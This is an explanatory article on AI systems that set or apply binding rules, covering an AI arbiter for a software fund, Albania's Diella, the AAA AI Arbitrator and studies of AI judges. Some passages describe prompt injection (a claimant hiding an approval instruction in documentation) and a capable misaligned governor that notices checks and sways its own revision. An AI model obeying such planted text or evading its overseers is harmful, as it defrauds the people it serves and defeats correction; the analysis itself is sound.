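# AI systems as governors of markets and institutions: the case for them, alignment risks and large near-term losses

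## What it means for an AI system to govern

An AI governor is an artificial intelligence system whose output sets or applies rules that bind people, firms or other programs. For example, a system that picks the winner of a public tender or sets how much collateral a borrower must post is an AI governor if its decision takes effect. A chatbot that suggests wording for a contract is not, because the person who asked can ignore the suggestion. An AI arbiter is an AI governor that decides individual disputes or claims, roughly as a small-claims judge or an insurance adjuster does.

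People have proposed AI governors for settling disputes, awarding contracts, allocating funds, setting market rules and supervising banks, and some institutions have begun to try them. The most ambitious version covers a whole economy. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, admitted deep uncertainty but suggested that AI systems aligned with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. The Windows on Theory blog post *All Watched Over* (2026) links that suggestion to the image of "an AI benevolent dictator".

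Most proposals are far more modest, and a small example shows better how they work. Suppose a group of firms depends on the same free accounting software and pays into a shared fund to maintain it. The fund holds $2 million and has promised a contractor $20,000 for a working, documented tool that exports records in the tax authority's format. She submits her code, a test report and a short account of what she did. Someone must then decide whether this is the work the fund agreed to buy. Ordinarily, a committee of members would read the submission, debate it and vote. Here, an AI arbiter reads it and returns "pay" or "do not pay".

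If the money sits in a bank account, a treasurer still has to make the transfer, and she can refuse. Much of the writing on AI governors comes from people who work with blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep in common so that no single owner can quietly alter them. Instead of a treasurer, they often have in mind a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically when its conditions are met. The firms might also run the fund as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which holds funds on a blockchain and decides by its members' votes.

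In a January 2026 post, which LunarCrush reproduces, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, complained that the term "DAO" now mostly means "a treasury controlled by token holder voting", a design he called inefficient and vulnerable to capture. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) adds that he wanted new designs to deal with decision fatigue, and that he saw a use for AI there. This fatigue explains much of the appeal of an AI arbiter, since very few members want to read a contractor's test report.

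A smart contract cannot access anything outside its blockchain, so it depends on an oracle, the source from which a smart contract or market takes facts about the world, such as a share price, an election result or whether an export tool works. The fund's AI arbiter is in effect an oracle for a question that calls for judgement. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider separates deterministic parts of governance, which run by fixed rules, such as elections to a legislature, from nondeterministic parts, where an agent decides although the answer is not obvious, such as debate within the legislature. Working systems, in his account, seem always to mix the two. People trust the fixed parts because no one can change how the rules apply on a whim. An AI arbiter connected to a smart contract looks like a fixed part because it is all software, but its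 central decision is discretionary, so the trust that the payment code has earned does not carry over to the model.

### Player, interface, rules, objective

In his January 2024 essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, Buterin sorted the ways AI could enter such mechanisms into four roles and rated each.

- AI as a player takes part in a mechanism whose rules and rewards come from elsewhere, as a trading program does on an exchange. He gave this role the highest viability.
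- AI as an interface helps a person to use the mechanism, for example by explaining what a transaction will do before she signs it, or by warning her of a scam. He saw high potential and some risk.
- AI as the rules means that a blockchain, a DAO or a similar mechanism calls on a model directly for its decisions. "AI judges" were his example, and his advice was to tread very carefully.
- AI as the objective turns the arrangement round: the mechanism exists in order to build and maintain an AI system that people can then use for other things. He found this intriguing but further off.

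The contractor's arbiter falls under "rules", the role that drew Buterin's strongest warning. A prediction market shows why he preferred AI systems as players. It sells contracts that pay out if a given event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes Buterin's description, in which bettors make predictions, readers read them, and the market's output is a public good. An AI system can join as one more bettor without any change to the mechanism. If it stakes $500 on the wrong outcome, it loses $500 to somebody who judged better, and the market carries on. Buterin also thought cheap AI bettors could make it worth running markets on questions too small for people to bother with.

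If the same model is the rule instead, it loses nothing when it wrongly concludes that the export tool works, while the fund loses $20,000. More important, people have a different incentive when they find its weaknesses. A person who spots a bias in an AI bettor makes money by betting against it, which corrects the price. With an AI arbiter, she makes money by repeatedly sending it work that exploits the bias, so she has every reason to keep the bias secret. Buterin added that keeping the model secret prevents outsiders from inspecting it, while publishing it lets attackers practice against it.

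He saw promise in applications that rely on a single trusted AI, but warned that many of the assumptions behind this approach could fail, and that this mattered most where the stakes were high.

The distinction between player and rule is also less clear than the list implies. If AI traders make most of the trades in a market, and a lending program takes its prices from that market, those traders jointly set the prices that determine which borrowers lose their collateral. Although no one appointed them, these players together come close to being a rule.

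### One decision from evidence to revision

The contractor's claim passes through five stages, and each has its own way of going wrong.

An AI arbiter can be manipulated through the evidence it receives. It never tries the export tool at a real tax office, so it relies on a file written mostly by the person who wants the money. An adversarial input is evidence or text designed to make a model reach the decision its author wants. If a language model treats the planted text as an instruction instead of as material to judge, the attack is a prompt injection. For example, a claimant might hide an instruction deep in the tool's documentation for any automated reviewer to approve the claim. Buterin warned of almost exactly this case in September 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*, he said that if an AI system allocates funding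 for contributions, people "WILL" feed it a jailbreak, meaning text that gets a model to drop its restrictions, along with a demand for the money. A human committee can also be fooled by a doctored test report, but it is unlikely to obey an instruction in a footnote.

Next the model judges the file against an objective. For the fund, that objective is a line or two of text about working, documented tools, plus whatever the model learned in training about what good work looks like. Two kinds of failure can occur at this stage. One is shared error, a mistake repeated across many cases because one model, or several similar models, decided them all. Committee members also misread files, but they misread different files in different ways, whereas an arbiter that mistakes an unusual test format for a failed test will reject every contractor who uses that format. The other is misalignment, in which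 a system pursues aims that differ from what its principals (the people it acts for, here the member firms) intended. The firms want software that works, but a model trained on the committee's past approvals may have learned to favour long documentation instead, because the two tended to go together, and on most files nobody could tell the difference.

The next step is execution. The smart contract sends the $20,000, perhaps within seconds, before any treasurer can question it. If the decision was a mistake, the fund has now lost money, and getting it back depends on the contractor's goodwill or on a court. Execution also makes unstable feedback possible, a failure that no single case reveals and that can happen even when every step follows the rules exactly. Suppose that the fund holds its reserves in its own tradable tokens, and that its rules cut payments whenever the tokens' price falls.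 The cut alarms the holders, they sell, the price falls further, and the rules cut payments again.

The affected party may then appeal, usually to a human reviewer. This review can become a formality, because a reviewer who reads the arbiter's summary but not the file will mostly confirm the summary. Even an appeal system that works perfectly for contractors who were wrongly denied payment will miss wrongful payments, since a contractor who gets $20,000 for a broken tool won't complain. Catching those payments requires a member of the fund who has the right to object and the patience to look for them.

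Finally, the members revise the rule. They may reword the objective, replace the model, lower the cap on payments, or restore their committee. This stage fails when the members can no longer make such changes, and that failure is the most serious because revision is how they repair the damage done at all the other stages. The smart contract may have no provision for amendment. The people who knew how to assess claims may have left. Contractors who do well under the current arbiter may have acquired enough votes to protect it. If the model is capable enough, the members may also rely on the arbiter's own analysis when they consider whether to keep it.

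### How much authority

Two funds could run the same model on the same files and face very different risks, depending on what each does with the output. Most arrangements give the model one of four degrees of authority.

| Degree of authority | What happens to the contractor's claim | What can stop a mistaken "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The committee reads the file and the model's opinion, then votes | The committee's own reading |
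| Drafts for a human signature | The model writes the decision and the treasurer signs it | The treasurer, if she refuses to sign |
| Decides subject to appeal | The decision takes effect after, say, 14 days unless someone objects | A member who notices in time |
| Decides and executes | The smart contract pays at once | Nothing; the fund must try to recover the money |

The move from drafting decisions to making them, subject to appeal, matters most because it changes what happens when no one responds. An inattentive treasurer holds up every payment while the model only drafts, but lets every payment through once the model decides.

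*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that people are already governed *with* AI but will not be fully governed *by* it any time soon. Advising and drafting fit the word "with", and the two higher degrees come nearer to "by". The boundary is sharp on paper, but in practice it depends on how much attention people have to spare. If the treasurer receives 300 drafts a month and has two hours for them, she can give each one 24 seconds. She still signs every payment, but the fund has in substance moved up a degree without a vote by the members. Buterin also sees limited attention as the problem with DAOs and democracies generally. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he pointed out that participants may face thousands of proposals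 across many fields and lack the time or expertise for even one of those fields.

Risk depends on the sums involved as well as the degree of authority. An arbiter that decides and executes payments of up to $50, with a daily ceiling, may be less dangerous than a system that only drafts the award of a $200 million contract for a tired official to approve.

### Two dangers

On 21 February 2026 Buterin wrote on X that "AI becomes the government" is a dystopian idea, because a weak AI in that position produces "slop" (careless machine-made output) and a strong one makes the arrangement "doom-maximizing". He proposed that AI should instead help people take part in decisions. Two days earlier he had made the same argument about autonomous AI agents, in a reply to a developer who had described building one. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*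 quotes him as objecting to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, which he thought produces slop for now and will risk an "irreversible anti-human outcome" once AI is powerful. Feedback distance also helps in comparing the degrees of authority, since with each step up, more time passes, and usually more money is at stake, before anyone can correct a wrong output.

These social media posts assert the two dangers without arguing for them at length, and each half of the claim needs a different kind of support.

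"Slop" understates the danger from weak systems because it suggests only badly written decisions, and an arbiter with access to a treasury can do more harm than that. If one prompt injection works against the fund's arbiter, it will probably work again, and at $20,000 a claim, a hundred fraudulent claims would empty the $2 million fund. This can happen to any model that has authority and a flaw that somebody else finds first, even if the model is not clever and has no goals of its own. *Slopworld 2035*, a story with an analysis attached, describes an extreme case in which AI that is dumber than people disempowers and destroys humanity, because people driven by hype, overconfidence and greed put it in charge of things it cannot do. The scenario is fiction and is not evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that a weak system can be dangerous if people entrust too much to it.

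The danger from strong systems has a different source. As models improve, they misread fewer test reports, which gives the fund's members good reason to raise the payment cap, shorten the appeal period and disband the committee. This may go well if the system's aims match theirs, as the hopeful picture of AI systems distributing resources assumes. If the aims differ, the members have handed control to a system that can recognise when they are checking it, argue persuasively for its own rulings, and influence the revision that was supposed to correct it. Its good record would not show that its aims match theirs, because a capable system with the wrong aims could have compiled the same record.

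Buterin's sentence leaves out the intermediate range of capability, where a model is reliable enough to judge an export tool but not yet capable enough to threaten anybody. Whether that range exists probably depends on the decision. It is fairly plausible for a $20,000 claim, if there is a fortnight to object and a committee that still knows how to read the file. It is much less plausible for supervising a banking system, where weak models could already do enormous damage and only a very strong one would be worth having.

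## Where AI already decides, and how much authority it has

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented Diella, a virtual minister for public procurement, the process by which a state buys things such as roads and medicines. He said that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders. Taken literally, his statement gives Diella the third or fourth degree of authority. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* describes the sector as worth billions. Diella had started as a virtual assistant that helped citizens navigate e-Albania, the state's platform for online services.

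Rama has claimed much less in other statements. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as denying that the government was delegating final decisions to Diella, whose job would be to process data and return answers quickly. In 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing. According to its Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every stage of the process, while decision-making "will remain human".

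Rama's speech that day is also the best guide to how much of the system exists. He said the state was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system, and he described most of Diella's work there in the future tense. Each business would have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so bidders would not have to collect certificates from one office after another. Diella would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Neither Rama nor his government has identified a tender that Diella has evaluated or awarded. So Diella has no authority in procurement yet, and the planned system sounds like one that advises officials and drafts for them.

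The government still has larger ambitions for AI in procurement. In March 2026, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026), Rama set a 2027 deadline for modernising procurement with AI, which he presented as part of Albania's bid to join the European Union. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, wanted AI in procurement by autumn of the year after a UN agency agreed to give the state's central purchasing body six months of technical support. 24-ore's *Rama* quotes the prime minister as dreaming of a process that runs entirely through AI, though he called this complicated. That dream is hard to reconcile with a promise that people will still make the decisions, unless he means that AI would handle only the paperwork.

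At the same presentation Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would focus on particular procurement processes while Diella oversees and administers procedures. Albeu quotes him saying Gjoni "will soon appear", so it was not yet operating. Rama also said that the process would not be confined to Diella's screen, contrary to what people had first heard, and that anyone with concerns could check it by hand, page by page, until the public came to believe in "rightful winners and deserving losers".

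A manual audit of this kind could work better for tenders than for the maintenance fund, where nobody who gains from a wrongful payment will report it. A wrongly awarded tender usually has a losing bidder with a motive to read the file and enough expertise to understand it. But by Rama's figures, 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid (the EU figure was 32.3%), so they had no losing bidder. Someone from outside the competition, such as a journalist or a state auditor, would have to read those files.

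According to his figures, the share of procedures in which officials negotiated directly with a supplier, without prior notice or competition, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. Albania made that improvement before it had built the new system, so the fair baseline for judging whether the AI helped is 2.4%.

The government's main argument for Diella is that nobody can bribe it. El País quotes Rama's line that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. But people still decide what the technology is for, what data it uses and who can change it. Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime have since put the director of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest. El País reports that the allegations range from rigging tenders to kidnapping and intimidating a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from one. A court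 may yet reject the allegations, but they show why, when a program scores the bids, it makes sense to look for corruption among the people who run it. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told the paper that AI in the hands of a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power.

### From filing to award

Arbitration offers a clearer case because an institution has published the rules its AI works by. Two parties agree to have a private person settle their dispute instead of a court, and courts generally enforce the result. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has administered arbitrations since 1926, has offered an "AI Arbitrator" since November 2025. It built the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled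 by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025).

Suppose a roofer says a builder owes her $18,000. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, she files online, describes the dispute, states the sum and pays $2,500 to cover the association's fees and a human arbitrator's pay. The builder has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If he declines, she gets her $2,500 back, and the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract calls for it.

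If the builder agrees, the two sides exchange documents. The roofer has ten business days to send her argument and evidence, the builder has ten to answer, and she has ten more to reply. There are no live witnesses, and neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions. If both sides use all their time without an extension, the exchange ends about eight weeks after she filed.

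The American Arbitration Association uses software that summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities in a case, and each party can correct or comment on the summaries. The software also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster, though the association will replace the arbitrator if a party objects because of bias or a similar reason. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the software prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator edits, and then an analysis of each issue, on which the arbitrator can give feedback. It uses these to draft an award with reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft and then signs it, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

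After the award is signed, either side has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct a clerical, typographical or calculation error, but the arbitrator cannot reopen the decision itself. The roofer can have her award entered as a judgment in any federal or state court with jurisdiction.

### What the signature is worth

Formally, the AI Arbitrator has the second degree of authority, in which the AI drafts and a person signs. The association says in its public FAQ that the tool makes no case decisions on its own and that only the human arbitrator decides. Under the rules, however, both parties consent, by choosing the process, to have the AI Arbitrator make a "preliminary decision", which the human then reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The rules' description seems more accurate, because a draft award that sets out who pays whom, how much and why is a decision in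 everything except legal effect.

How much the arbitrator adds depends on the review, which could be thin in practice. The arbitrator learns about the case through the software's summaries and analysis of the issues, so an argument the software overlooked may never come up unless a party noticed the gap at the comment stage. The fee also limits the arbitrator's time. If, say, $1,500 of the roofer's fee goes to an arbitrator who charges $500 an hour, it buys three hours, which is enough to check a short file carefully but hardly enough to write a new award whenever the draft seems doubtful. This is far more time than the treasurer's 24 seconds per payment, but the arbitrator faces the same kind of time pressure.

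The parties can't check how carefully the arbitrator worked, either, because they never see the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the roofer loses, she can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft completely or signed it unread. The most useful number the association could publish is the share of drafts whose outcome its arbitrators changed. A low share could mean either good drafts or tired reviewers. To help distinguish these, the association would ideally also publish the results of a test in which some arbitrators receive drafts with planted mistakes.

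The rules also let the parties give the same model less authority. They can agree at the start that the award will be advisory only. Neither party can then cite it in another proceeding, and no court can enter it as a judgment unless both consent.

### Savings and growth

The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator saves 35 to 45% in cost and 20 to 25% in time. These are its own early figures for two-party disputes argued on documents alone, and they do not measure whether the awards are correct. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same numbers on 13 October 2025, before the tool was available for live cases, and attributed them to "early testing". The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the tool had not yet issued its first award as of March 2026. The original figures therefore did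 not come from cases the tool had finished, though they may still prove right and sound plausible for short files that mostly need sorting.

Quinn Emanuel attributed the slow start partly to the need for both sides to consent. That makes sense, since a builder who owes $18,000 has little reason to speed up an order to pay it. Consent will be easier to get if companies write the AI process into their contracts in advance, and the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) advises lawyers to consider whether to address AI in new agreements. Existing clauses that name the association's rules don't commit anyone to the AI version. But consent given in advance would also mean less, because a small subcontractor who signs a large builder's standard form probably hasn't read the clause and has little chance of changing it.

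The association always intended to use the AI Arbitrator beyond construction. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* quotes Andrew Barton, one of the association's vice presidents, as saying that it was treating the system as "a platform, not a one-off tool". In May 2026 the National Law Review still described a service for construction claims of up to $25,000, with disputes between insurers and healthcare providers to follow. The association now also offers it for two-party, documents-only commercial cases, and gives the same savings figures for these as for construction cases. Its longer-term plans include multi-party and cross-border cases.

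Commercial disputes are a harder test for the software than construction disputes. The 1,500 awards that the association cites all come from construction, where the same questions recur: whether the work was finished, whether it was late and who approved the extra cost. A dispute over a distribution agreement may depend on commercial customs that appear nowhere in those awards. The software also chooses the human arbitrator, and that choice matters more as the software takes on more kinds of dispute, because an arbitrator who knows the trade could catch errors about its customs.

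No court had ruled by May 2026 on whether an award from an AI-assisted process is enforceable, according to the National Law Review.

### A step down and a step up

The association also sells the AI Arbitrator's analysis without any authority attached. In March 2026 it announced the Resolution Simulator, a tool for one party to a documents-only construction dispute (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The roofer could upload her side of the case and receive a simulated decision that binds nobody. This is the first degree of authority, advice only, and at its best it may do more good than the arbitrator itself, because a claimant who learns that her case is weak can settle before spending $2,500. She can also rehearse her case against the reasoning the AI Arbitrator may later use to draft her award.

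ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian firm, launched aiADR, a service for disputes over small sums, on 4 August. It charges a fixed fee and promises to finish in less than two months. The firm says the AI identifies the issues, makes findings of fact and law and reaches a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that its reasoning is sound before the firm releases it.

Both services put a person between the model and the parties, so both belong in the second degree. The AAA's arbitrator shapes the analysis before the draft exists and has to finalise an award that is legally her own. The reviewer at ADR Chambers has a smaller role, which is to check whether the reasoning in a finished award is sound. That is a weaker standard than checking whether the result is correct, because the reasoning can be sound even when the software has misread an invoice it relies on. If the reviewer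 does not go back to the invoice, the service is close to the third degree but lacks the objection period that makes that degree tolerable.

Economic pressures favour this lighter review. Allan Stitt, the president of ADR Chambers, said that small disputes were for years the hardest to serve well, because they took too much time and money for the sums at stake. A human arbitrator's hours are a large part of that cost, so careful review is hardest to afford in the cases that gain most from AI. Lighter review may be acceptable for a $3,000 dispute if nobody would otherwise hear the case.

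### Judges that nobody appointed

None of these systems both makes decisions and carries them out. As an example of AI with that much authority, Buterin pointed to social media ranking systems, which are much older than AI arbitration. He observed that they already act as unaccountable AI judges.

A ranking system determines which posts appear in a person's feed and in what order. Suppose a bakery takes most of its orders through posts that usually reach 10,000 people, and one week the system ranks them lower, so they reach 300. The bakery has lost money because a model applied a rule to it. The decision took effect immediately, and the bakery received no complaint to answer and no explanation. It may not even know that anything was decided. The platform makes too many of these decisions for people to approve each one.

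Buterin's comparison to judging holds for the effect on the bakery, though not for its rights. When a few platforms carry most of the attention in a trade, their ranking rules bind the people who work in it much as a market regulator's rules do. A newspaper editor who drops a story isn't a judge, and has less power than these platforms because the writer can take the story to another paper. But the bakery has no right to an audience, whereas the roofer has a legal right to her $18,000 if the builder owes it.

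It also shows that a system's title is a poor guide to its authority. Albania's "minister" has yet to award a contract, and the AI "Arbitrator" cannot issue an award until a person signs it, while the systems that act alone gained that authority without a title and with little public debate. One likely reason is that ranking systems developed inside products, where each extension of their authority was an engineering decision, whereas tenders and arbitration awards already had a legal form that included a signature.

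| System and degree of authority | What it decides | Value at stake | Who signs | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella (none yet in procurement; planned to support officials) | Planned: oversight of specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation | State contracts in a sector worth billions | Officials, according to the government | Planned: anyone with concerns can check the process by hand |
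| Gjoni (announced only) | Particular procurement processes, alongside Diella | As for Diella | Officials, according to the government | As for Diella |
| AAA Resolution Simulator (advises) | A simulated outcome for one party | Nothing directly; it may shape a settlement | Nobody | None needed |
| AAA AI Arbitrator (drafts for a signature) | Who pays whom in a two-party dispute on documents | Up to $25,000 in construction as of May 2026; now commercial cases too | A human arbitrator | Correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors; then the courts |
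| ADR Chambers' aiADR (drafts, with a lighter review) | Findings and outcome in a small dispute | Small sums | A human arbitrator reviews the award before release | The launch announcement describes none |
| Social-media ranking (decides and executes) | How many people see a post | Audience, and the income that depends on it | Nobody | Often none for a low ranking |

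## What AI governors could do better than people

Advocates of AI governors claim that these systems would cost less and so serve more people, treat similar cases alike, be impossible to bribe, keep up with fast markets, and give rivals who distrust each other's officials a neutral third party. Large experiments bear on the first two claims, but the other three rest mostly on argument.

For all five, the fair comparison is with the institution that would otherwise decide, at its usual speed and with its usual faults, rather than with an ideal one. A tiler whose customer owes her $3,000 may well be choosing between software and writing off the money.

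### Cost and access

The argument about cost is strongest where judges are scarce. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. These figures come from *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which reports a large field experiment with generative AI in Pakistan's trial courts.

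Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course without the tool. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The researchers estimated savings of roughly $38.50 per dollar spent, and at least $10 under cautious assumptions. Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed does not seem to have come from careless rulings.

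This is good evidence for an AI adviser but much weaker evidence for an AI governor, because JudgeGPT never decided a case. The training steered judges towards using it to polish and summarise text and away from open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to spot. The gains may therefore have come from the tasks furthest from judging. An AI arbiter could save far more of a judge's time, but the appeal figures are a poor guide to the quality of its rulings, because the judges in Pakistan could always delete a bad paragraph. Appeals also don't reveal errors in cases where the wronged litigant can't afford to appeal.

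*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) argues for fully automated arbitration, which it describes as predictable, efficient and "very cheap". The people making this argument also built a system, Judge.AI. The American Arbitration Association claims smaller savings and still pays a human to sign the award.

How much money an AI arbiter saves depends on how much its decisions cost to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how several language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public tenders. On average, they scored 72% for factual correctness and below 40% for legal reasoning. The judges who marked the exam said one model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably do better, but careful reading is the expense that an AI arbiter is supposed to remove. A second model could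 not replace the judges in this case, because its grades differed substantially from theirs.

### Bail in New York

The claim about consistency has the most research behind it, and the best-known study concerns bail. After an arrest, a judge must decide whether to release the defendant or jail him until trial. The decision depends on predicting what he will do if released, which a computer can also attempt. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City arrest records and simulated the results of letting it decide. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law directed judges to consider.

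According to the working-paper version by Kleinberg and colleagues, the judges' main problem was that they treated noise as signal. For example, a nervous manner might sway a judge even if nervous defendants return to court as reliably as calm ones. An algorithm that uses only the charge and the criminal record can't be swayed by a defendant's manner.

But the comparison is flawed, because researchers see how a defendant behaves only if a judge released him. Suppose two men have identical records, and the judge jails the one who threatened a witness in the corridor. The data then show an outcome only for the other man, who goes home and causes no trouble. An algorithm trained on such data will rate men with this record as low risk and recommend releasing the next one who threatens a witness. Its decisions appear better than the judge's because nobody can observe the cases in which it would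 have been wrong.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, even though they see similar mixes of defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the researchers have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. In both cases, 20 of 100 defendants are jailed, and the researchers know how the other 80 behaved after release.

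This method works only when the algorithm adds people to those the lenient judge jailed. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judge kept in jail. The researchers had to estimate outcomes for those people from released defendants with similar records, and the headline figures depend partly on these estimates. The figures also depend on judges having no legitimate aims beyond those the algorithm measures. If a judge releases a riskier defendant because the defendant is the only carer for two children, the algorithm's measure counts that as an error, but the public might not.

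Later work suggests that the algorithm's advantage is real but depends on the conditions. An earlier experiment had found that laypeople predicted reoffending as well as a statistical algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it and got nearly the same result, but algorithms predicted better than people in three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when people did not immediately learn whether each prediction was right. This is closer to a judge's work, since judges rarely get immediate feedback and may never get any.

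How people use a prediction also matters. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, by Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two of the researchers behind the bail study, points out that criminal justice already relies widely on algorithms in some form. A person usually still makes the final decision. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about an imaginary defendant, and some also saw an estimate of his risk of reoffending. With the estimate, the probability that judges would imprison an affluent defendant fell from 59.5% to 44.4%, while for a relatively poor one it rose from 45.8% to 61.2%. Outcomes became less equal because the judges applied a consistent algorithm inconsistently. This could be a reason to keep such scores out of court or to let the algorithm decide alone, and the experiment can't settle which.

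### The same case for judges and models

Researchers can check a bail decision against its later outcome, but most disputes have no such outcome. For these, they have instead given judges and language models the same case and changed some details that should affect the ruling and some that should not.

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) had 32 US federal judges spend 55 minutes each on an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied which way an earlier ruling pointed and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Only the earlier ruling was legally relevant, but it had no detectable effect on the judges, while the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons focused on precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendants' characters.

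In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) ran the same experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. They then tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. They report that it sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

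Law students also took part in the original research, and they decided much as GPT-4o did. If experienced judges are better at judging than students are, the model's fidelity to precedent may be a sign of inexperience rather than an advantage. Posner and Saran conclude that whether AI is the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have failed to settle for centuries.

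Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (January 2026), gave newer models a different case, which Klerman and Spamann (2024) had put to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. The outcome of the case, a fictitious car accident, depended on whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some judges had to choose between the two by a fixed rule and others by a looser standard. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, and no sympathy effect. The lack of a sympathy effect makes it less certain that the contrast in the war crimes case holds for judges generally. In *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard, though some other models did not.

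A perfect score here means less than it seems to, because Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error. They acknowledged that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a loose standard may be using the discretion it gives her. Posner asked in a 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

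Katz and Zamir (2026) found similar rigidity in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models' answers varied much less than people's did. But models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law, while people balanced the two. Everyone probably wants the terms applied strictly for the maintenance fund, which promised to pay for a working, documented tool. Strict application is less attractive when a tenant has paid her rent a day late because she was in hospital.

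### Consistent with what?

Models can ignore a sympathetic defendant and still be unstable in other ways. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen criticise the hope that language models can make judging objective by supplying evidence of what legal words mean to ordinary people. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested that use and found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. A judge who consults a model may therefore get an answer that depends on how she phrased the question. Requiring every judge to use the same template would remove this variation, but someone would have to justify the template's wording.

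Agreement between models can also mislead, because the models may share the same errors. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people grade legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other far more than the people did on how comprehensive the reasoning was (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the people's consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. That consensus is an unreliable standard too, since the people agreed so little. But a litigant who appealed from one of these models to another would mostly get the same opinion twice.

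The same doubt applies to a more favourable result. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from models with sentences from judges, using the judges' average as the benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, which the study takes as a sign of greater accuracy. But being close to the average doesn't show that a sentence is right, because the average itself may be wrong. Suppose five judges give sentences of two, three, four, five and six years. Their average is four years, and they miss it by 1.2 years on average. A model that always gives four and a half years misses it by only half a year. If the right sentence was two years, though, the model is wrong by two and a half years, while the judges are wrong by two years on average. Being close to the average does still benefit a defendant who would otherwise have drawn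 the harshest judge.

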